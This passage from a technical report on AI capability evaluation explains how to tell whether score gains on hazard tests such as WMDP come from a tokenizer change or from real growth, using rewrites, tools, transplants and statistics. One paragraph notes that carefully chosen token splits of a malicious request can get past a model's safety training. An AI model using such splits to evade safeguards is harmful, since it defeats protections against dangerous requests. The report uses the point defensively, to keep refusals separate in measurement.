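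If both tokenizers are public, a better remedy is to compare scores on a notation that the new tokenizer splits differently with scores on one that it splits by the same rule. The switch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o changed how Base64 strings are split but kept the rule for long numbers. If the model had become better at handling strings of all kinds, scores on both should have risen. A gain on Base64 alone would be better evidence of a tokenizer effect, although extra training on encoded text could also produce it.

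The evaluator also has to consider how high the scores already were. Suppose plain-language items rise from 85 to 92% and notation-heavy items from 40 to 57%. The gains are 7 and 17 points, but the plain-language items had room for only 15. Statisticians often use log-odds instead of percentage points, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of correct answers. On that scale both gains are about 0.7, and the apparent difference disappears. The evidence for a conclusion is weak if it depends on which scale the evaluator chooses.

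### Matched-split rewrites

A matched-split rewrite reformats an item so that the old and new tokenizers divide its notation the same way. The evaluator gives both model versions the standard item and the rewrite. If the new version improves more on the standard item than on the rewrite, the extra improvement may come from the changed split.

Evaluators can sometimes control for a tokenizer change by using an equivalent string. In SMILES, bromomethane can be written as `BrC` or `CBr`. The pre-splitting rule in o200k cuts `BrC` and the one in cl100k doesn't, but both leave `CBr` in one piece. The two vocabularies might still divide `CBr` differently, so the evaluator has to check the final tokens.

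Putting spaces between all the characters works more generally. Almost every vocabulary has tokens for single letters, so `G A A T T C` should give both model versions one letter at a time. Spaces aren't part of SMILES notation, so a chemistry item also needs an instruction to ignore them. The evaluator should add the same instruction to the standard item so that the two prompts differ only in spacing.

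An evaluator can check the result for Claude only with token counts. If each added letter raises the count by the same amount in both versions, whichever letter it is, then both versions probably receive the letters separately. The same check would be poor evidence for longer pieces.

### A worked example

The following scores are invented:

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
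| Standard notation | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Matched-split rewrite | 52% | 66% | 14 points |

The new version gained 14 points even when the strings were split the same way, so the new split can't easily explain all of the improvement. The remaining eight points are associated with the change in split, since rewriting the items raised the old version's score by 12 points and the new version's by only four.

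With 100 different items in each of the four cells and independent answers, the eight points have a standard error of:

*√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 100] = 0.097*

The standard error is 9.7 points, which is larger than the estimated effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to 27 points, so the result is compatible with a large split effect, no effect, or a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

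Using the same items in all four cells makes the estimate more precise, because a hard item tends to be hard for both versions and in both formats. For each item, the evaluator counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and calculates:

*d = (new − old, standard notation) − (new − old, rewrite)*

Suppose *d* is 1 for 20 of the 100 items, −1 for 12 and 0 for the other 68. The average is still eight points, but the standard error falls to 5.6. If the same proportions hold in larger tests, the results are:

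| Design | Items per cell | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items in each cell | 100 | 9.7 points | −11 to 27 |
| Different items in each cell | 400 | 4.9 points | −2 to 18 |
| Different items in each cell | 1,160 | 2.9 points | 2 to 14 |
| Same items in every cell | 100 | 5.6 points | −3 to 19 |
| Same items in every cell | 400 | 2.8 points | 3 to 13 |

Pairing the items here lets an evaluator detect the same effect with about a third as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of eight points, an evaluator needs roughly 1,160 items per cell without pairing and 380 with it.

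Runcie and colleagues use a simpler paired method, McNemar's test, to compare two models on the same questions. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and compares how many of the rest each model got right. Running each benchmark ten times, as Justen did, reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but it can't make up for a small number of questions.

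Some hazard tests have enough questions to help separate a tokenizer effect from real growth. WMDP's cyber part has more than 1,000 questions on assembly code, source code and network packets. Its chemistry part has only 78 on synthesis, and many of those may not contain chemical notation. For chemistry, an evaluator could add harmless questions about ordinary molecules. Runcie and colleagues generated all their questions with a program, so anyone can produce more. Such questions can show whether the way a tokenizer splits SMILES strings affects how well a model reads them, but not whether reading them helps with a chemical weapon.

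### When a rewrite changes more than the split

Even a precise estimate of eight points wouldn't prove that the split was the cause, because a rewrite can make an item easier or harder for other reasons. For example, some ChemIQ questions appear in two forms. One uses the molecule's canonical SMILES string, which a program writes in a fixed order, and the other uses a string that lists the same atoms in random order.

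| Shortest-path questions | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical string | 11.1% | 88.9% | 77.8 points |
| Random order | 5.6% | 55.6% | 50.0 points |

If an evaluator treated the random order as the rewrite, the calculation would give a split effect of 28 points between two models that share a tokenizer. Even with only 54 questions per cell, that is nearly three standard errors. Runcie and colleagues suggest a better explanation. In the canonical strings, one of the two marked atoms always comes first, so a model can often infer the distance from the position of the other. The random order removes that shortcut, and o3-mini's score fell further because it was better at using it.

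The result also depends on the task. On the reaction questions, o3-mini at its high setting scored 64% with random strings and 56% with canonical ones, though with 45 questions per form the difference could be chance. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), another test of reasoning about molecules, the order of the atoms made little difference to the larger gpt-oss model at high reasoning effort. It scored 49.5% with canonical strings and 47.2% with random ones, but 42.5% when the strings explicitly showed the alternating single and double bonds of rings, as in `C1=CC=CC=C1` instead of `c1ccccc1` for benzene. The model's tokenizer was the same in all three cases.

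Added difficulty cancels out when the evaluator compares gains if it affects both versions equally, but not if one version handles the new format better. Such a difference can arise even when the tokenizer stays the same, as when GPT-4's benefit from commas shrank between March and June 2023. An evaluator should therefore apply the same rewrites to two versions that share a tokenizer. If the eight points appear there too, the tokenizer switch isn't a good explanation for them.

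The separators also need controls, such as the misplaced separators that Singh and Strouse tried. In the answers they inspected, GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" a number by adding zeros to the end. Accuracy may drop in such a format only because the number looks like a mistake.

The effect of commas also depends on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 27 points with one example, from 68.5% to 95.6%, and by 22 points with eight. An evaluator who gave the old version one example and the new version eight would find a smaller effect from commas in the new version even if nothing else had changed.

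Wrong answers can provide further evidence. GPT-3.5 made 56 errors on addition problems written without commas whose answers had no more digits than the longer of the two numbers. In 53 of them it was off by one, nearly always in the last digit of an output token. If errors on a hazard test cluster at token boundaries and move when the boundaries move, the way the tokenizer splits the text is a likely cause. This check takes little work, but it requires published tokenizers and answers in which the evaluator can locate the mistake.

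### Giving both versions code tools

Code tools make a model less dependent on its tokenizer, so an evaluator can run both versions with and without a Python interpreter. The evaluator should provide the strings in files so that neither version has to copy them. For chemistry, the tools should include a library such as RDKit, which reads SMILES strings and can count a molecule's atoms in one line of code.

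Suppose a new model version raises a test score from 40% to 62% without tools, but only from 70% to 74% with them. The much smaller gain with tools suggests that the new version has mainly become better at handling strings. The tokenizer could be the reason, but so could better reasoning or more training on chemical notation, because a program that handles the strings for the model would shrink the gain in each case. A gain that shrinks with tools is therefore only weak evidence of a tokenizer effect.

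If the score with tools still rises, say from 50 to 70%, the new version has probably become better at planning or knows more chemistry, because how the tokenizer splits a string in a file hardly matters. The main alternative explanation is that it writes better code. To check this, the evaluator can add simple string tasks with no chemistry, such as finding a repeated sequence in a file. If both versions solve nearly all of them, a difference in basic coding skill is unlikely to explain the gain.

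Tools can also push scores so high that they have little room to rise. If the old version already gets 95% of the items right with tools, those items can no longer measure how much knowledge has grown, so a gain of three points doesn't mean the growth was small.

Alternatively, the evaluator can allow a lot of written reasoning, so that the model can spell out the string itself. But equal settings don't guarantee equal amounts of reasoning. In Runcie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 12,000 tokens per question with a budget of 8,192. The evaluator should record the number of tokens used and convert it for the new tokenizer.

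The scoring should accept every correct answer, whether or not the model used tools. Runcie and colleagues convert each predicted reaction product to a standard form before comparing it with the correct one, and they accept any systematic name that a program can translate back into the right molecule. If the scoring required an exact character match, a new version could lose points only because it wrote the same molecule as a different valid string.

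### Feeding an open-weight model other splits

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can choose the tokens directly without changing the text, which avoids the problems with separators and unusual formats. For example, Llama 3 normally receives digits in groups of three, but its vocabulary also has a token for each digit, so an evaluator can give it a number split the way Llama 2 would split it and compare the answers.

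A model has had no training on the unfamiliar split, so the comparison favours its usual one. A fall in accuracy may therefore reflect the lack of training, but a rise is strong evidence that the usual split lowers accuracy on that task. Zheng and colleagues found such a rise when they grouped Llama 3.1's digits from the right.

A single alternative split may happen to be a bad one, so it helps to try several. Ghosh and Jyothi pick at random from all possible splits of a text, with each split equally likely, and average the results over five random seeds. They re-split the whole question, including the answer options, but not the system prompt or the chat-format markers. For a hazard test, it would be better to re-split only the notation, because otherwise the effect on chemical strings gets mixed up with the effect on ordinary words.

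The answer format also affects how much performance a model loses. With random splits, Llama 3.1 kept 90% of its normal performance on short-answer tests but 86% on multiple-choice tests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model recovers as it writes because it reads its own words, which are in normal tokens.

Geh and colleagues (2025), cited by Ghosh and Jyothi, found that carefully chosen splits of a malicious request can get past a model's safety training. A hazard score could therefore rise under a new split because the model refuses less often, not because it reads the notation better. Evaluators should count refusals separately.

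### Transplanting a tokenizer

A more ambitious approach is to give a finished model another model's tokenizer. Tokens in both vocabularies keep their vectors, and the rest need new ones. If an evaluator could do this without damaging the model, they could test the old version with the new tokenizer and measure the split effect directly, separately from any effect the new tokenizer has on training.

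Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, describe a method that needs no further training. Call the model that supplies the tokenizer the donor and the model that receives it the recipient. For each missing token *t*, the method looks for a small set of shared tokens whose vectors add up approximately to the donor's vector for *t*:

*donor(t) ≈ α₁ × donor(a₁) + α₂ × donor(a₂) + … + αₖ × donor(aₖ)*

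It then applies the same weights to the recipient's vectors for those shared tokens:

*new(t) = α₁ × recipient(a₁) + α₂ × recipient(a₂) + … + αₖ × recipient(aₖ)*

At each step, the method adds the shared token that best matches what the tokens already chosen leave unexplained, then recalculates all the weights. Goddard and Neto recommend 64 shared tokens. The calculation takes a minute or two on one GPU, but it relies on the two models arranging their vectors similarly.

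The approximation can be rough. In one of their examples, which uses eight shared tokens, the vector for the Chinese character for fluorine gives "lithium" a larger weight (0.141) than "fluoride" (0.123). The vector is still recognisably related to chemistry, but a chemistry test may depend on telling one element from another.

They tried the method on three pairs of models. MMLU is the test of academic subjects mentioned earlier, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

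| Recipient | New tokenizer from | Digit rules | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion parameters | Llama 3 | different | 64.5% to 62.2% | 55.9% to 14.6% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | Qwen 2.5 | different | 36.7% to 36.4% | 6.8% to 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Mistral NeMo | same | 72.0% to 70.6% | 82.6% to 78.0% |

Transplants preserved most of the performance on MMLU but destroyed most of the arithmetic if the digit rules differed. (Like Altıntaş and colleagues, Goddard and Neto describe Mistral's newer tokenizer as giving every digit its own token, which makes the three-digit limit in the Docs.rs library look like an error.)

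Goddard and Neto blame the large losses on number tokens that have no counterpart in the other model. That explanation fits Mistral NeMo, which received more than 1,000 number tokens it had never used. Better vectors for the new tokens helped, as their method kept 14.6% on GSM8K, compared with 5.2% when every new token was given the same average vector.

The explanation doesn't fit the small Llama model. Qwen's tokenizer uses only single digits, and Llama 3 already has vectors for those. The GSM8K score was 1.44% whether the new vectors were set by Goddard and Neto's method, to averages or to zeros, so their quality evidently made no difference. The unfamiliar way of splitting numbers is the more likely cause, although a model that originally scored only 6.8% isn't well suited to measuring losses.

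In either case, the loss is much larger than one would expect from a real switch, where the developer trains the new model on the new tokens. Evaluators therefore can't use a transplant to measure how the change from Llama 2's single digits to Llama 3's groups of three affected test scores. A transplant is better suited to a switch that keeps the digit rule, such as the one from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. Even then, the matched pair in the table lost 12 points on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, so an evaluator couldn't attribute a fall of a few points to the split.

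Other published transfer methods did worse without training. ZeTT, which trains a separate network to produce the vectors, and FOCUS, which combines the vectors of similar shared tokens, both lowered the small Llama model's MMLU score from 36.7% to about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage, because FOCUS and several others assume that further training will follow.

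After training on two billion tokens of web text, ZeTT reached 31.5%, FOCUS 34.4% and Goddard and Neto's method 37.3%. Goddard and Neto write that training also helps with GSM8K, but their table of results after training doesn't include it. The original Llama model didn't receive the extra training. An evaluator who wants to use a transplant as evidence should train the original model on the same text, so that the two models differ only in their tokenizers.

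Developers have begun to use the technique on newer models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes replacing the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen 3 models with a Portuguese one of 49,000 tokens. The models kept much of their performance on harder benchmarks but did worse on easier ones that depend on predicting text well. Scores can therefore fall more on some types of test than on others even when what the model knows has not changed, which makes it harder for an evaluator to isolate an effect on one type of item.

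### Differential item functioning

An item in a human exam shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it favours one of two equally able groups, and psychometricians have formal methods for detecting this. For example, a mathematics question about baseball might be harder for students who don't know the game, even if they are as good at mathematics as those who do.

A common way to test for DIF is a logistic regression for each item:

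*ln[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group*

*P* is the probability of a correct answer. For a tokenizer switch, the test-takers are model versions, and the group is 0 for the old tokenizer and 1 for the new one. If β₂ is positive, the item favours the new group at the ability level defined as zero. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage changes with ability. For example, if β₂ = 0.8, β₃ = 0, and a version with the old tokenizer has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, an equally able version with the new one would have a 69% chance.

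To compare equally able model versions, evaluators need a measure of ability that the tokenizer change hasn't affected. They use anchor items for this, assuming that these items work the same way for both versions. Plain-language items are the obvious candidates. If two versions do equally well on them but one does better on SMILES items, the SMILES items show DIF.

Using prose items as anchors assumes that the tokenizer change doesn't affect them. This is doubtful for Claude, because Opus 4.7 also splits English prose more finely. Suppose a new tokenizer raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3 on prose and 0.9 on notation, with no growth in knowledge. An analysis anchored on prose would show ability growing by 0.3 and differential item functioning (DIF) of 0.6 on the notation items. If the tokenizer helped equally with all items, there would be no DIF, and the whole effect would appear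 as growth. If both tokenizers are published, an evaluator can choose anchor items that they split identically, but training may still have changed how much the new version knows about those items.

The small number of test-takers is an even bigger obstacle. Studies of human exams often have hundreds in each group, while an evaluator may have two or three model versions on each side of a tokenizer switch. Running one version 100 times measures that version more precisely but doesn't add test-takers. Any other change in the release, such as more code in the training data, would also appear as DIF. Pooling models from several developers doesn't solve either problem, because even Justen's 27 models would be a small sample, and models with different tokenizers also differ in many other ways.

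With only one model version on each side of the tokenizer change, a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can do little more than compare gains in log-odds. In the worked example, the log-odds rise by 0.90 with standard notation and by 0.58 with the rewrite. The difference of 0.31 is smaller than its standard error, which is 0.41 with 100 separate items per cell, so the DIF analysis doesn't make the evidence stronger.

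There seems to be no published DIF analysis of a tokenizer switch. The closest work is a regression by Ghosh and Jyothi, which predicted whether a model would answer a science question correctly when its text was split into tokens at random. The predictors were whether the model answered correctly with the usual split and how many tokens per word that split produced. In English, the coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11 (*p* = 0.021). If a question had an 80% chance of a correct answer, another with the same result under the usual split but one more token per word would have a 57% chance.

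This compares splits within a model instead of groups of test-takers, so it isn't DIF in the strict sense. But an evaluator could adapt it to a tokenizer switch by using the old version's result on an item and the change in the item's token count to predict whether the new version gets it right. If the split matters, items whose notation is tokenized most differently should show the largest gains or losses. The prediction would also need to include each item's length and subject, because the token counts of long strings tend to change more, and long items may also benefit more from better reasoning.

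### A minimum procedure with API access only

An outside evaluator usually can't see the weights of a closed model and may not have its tokenizer. The following steps need only the ability to send prompts, count tokens and use tools:

1. Send about 30 saved texts, including code, SMILES strings and gene sequences, to the token counters for both versions. If all the counts agree, apart from a small constant, the versions very probably share a tokenizer.
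2. Mark each test item as notation-heavy or plain-language before looking at the new version's answers.
3. Write a character-separated version of each notation-heavy item, and check the token counts of the separated strings in both versions.
4. Run both versions on all items, in both formats where there are two. Use the same examples and reasoning settings where possible, and convert the token budget.
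5. Repeat the notation-heavy items with a code interpreter and the strings in files.
6. Run a third version that shares a tokenizer with one of the other two, to see how much the results change without a switch.
7. Record refusals, badly formatted answers and attempts that ran out of tokens, and calculate the paired differences with confidence intervals.

The cost depends mainly on how much the models reason. With 400 notation-heavy items and three runs of each, testing three versions in both formats takes 7,200 answers, and the tool runs for the old and new versions add another 2,400. At o3-mini's average tokens per answer on ChemIQ, the total is about 16 million output tokens with low reasoning effort and 184 million with high effort. An evaluator with a small budget could start with low effort and repeat only the comparisons that look important at higher effort.

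The evaluator can then compare the pattern of gains with these cases:

| Result | Most plausible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Similar gains in both formats and with tools | growth in knowledge or skill | treat the gain as growth |
| Gain in both formats, but not with tools | better string handling, for whatever reason | check the amount of reasoning and the third version |
| Clearly larger gain with standard notation, and no such difference in the same-tokenizer pair | the new split helps | report the two gains separately in the trend |
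| Gain with the rewrite or with tools, but not with standard notation | the new split hides growth | start deeper testing |
| Confidence interval includes both zero and a large effect | not enough data | add items before correcting the trend |
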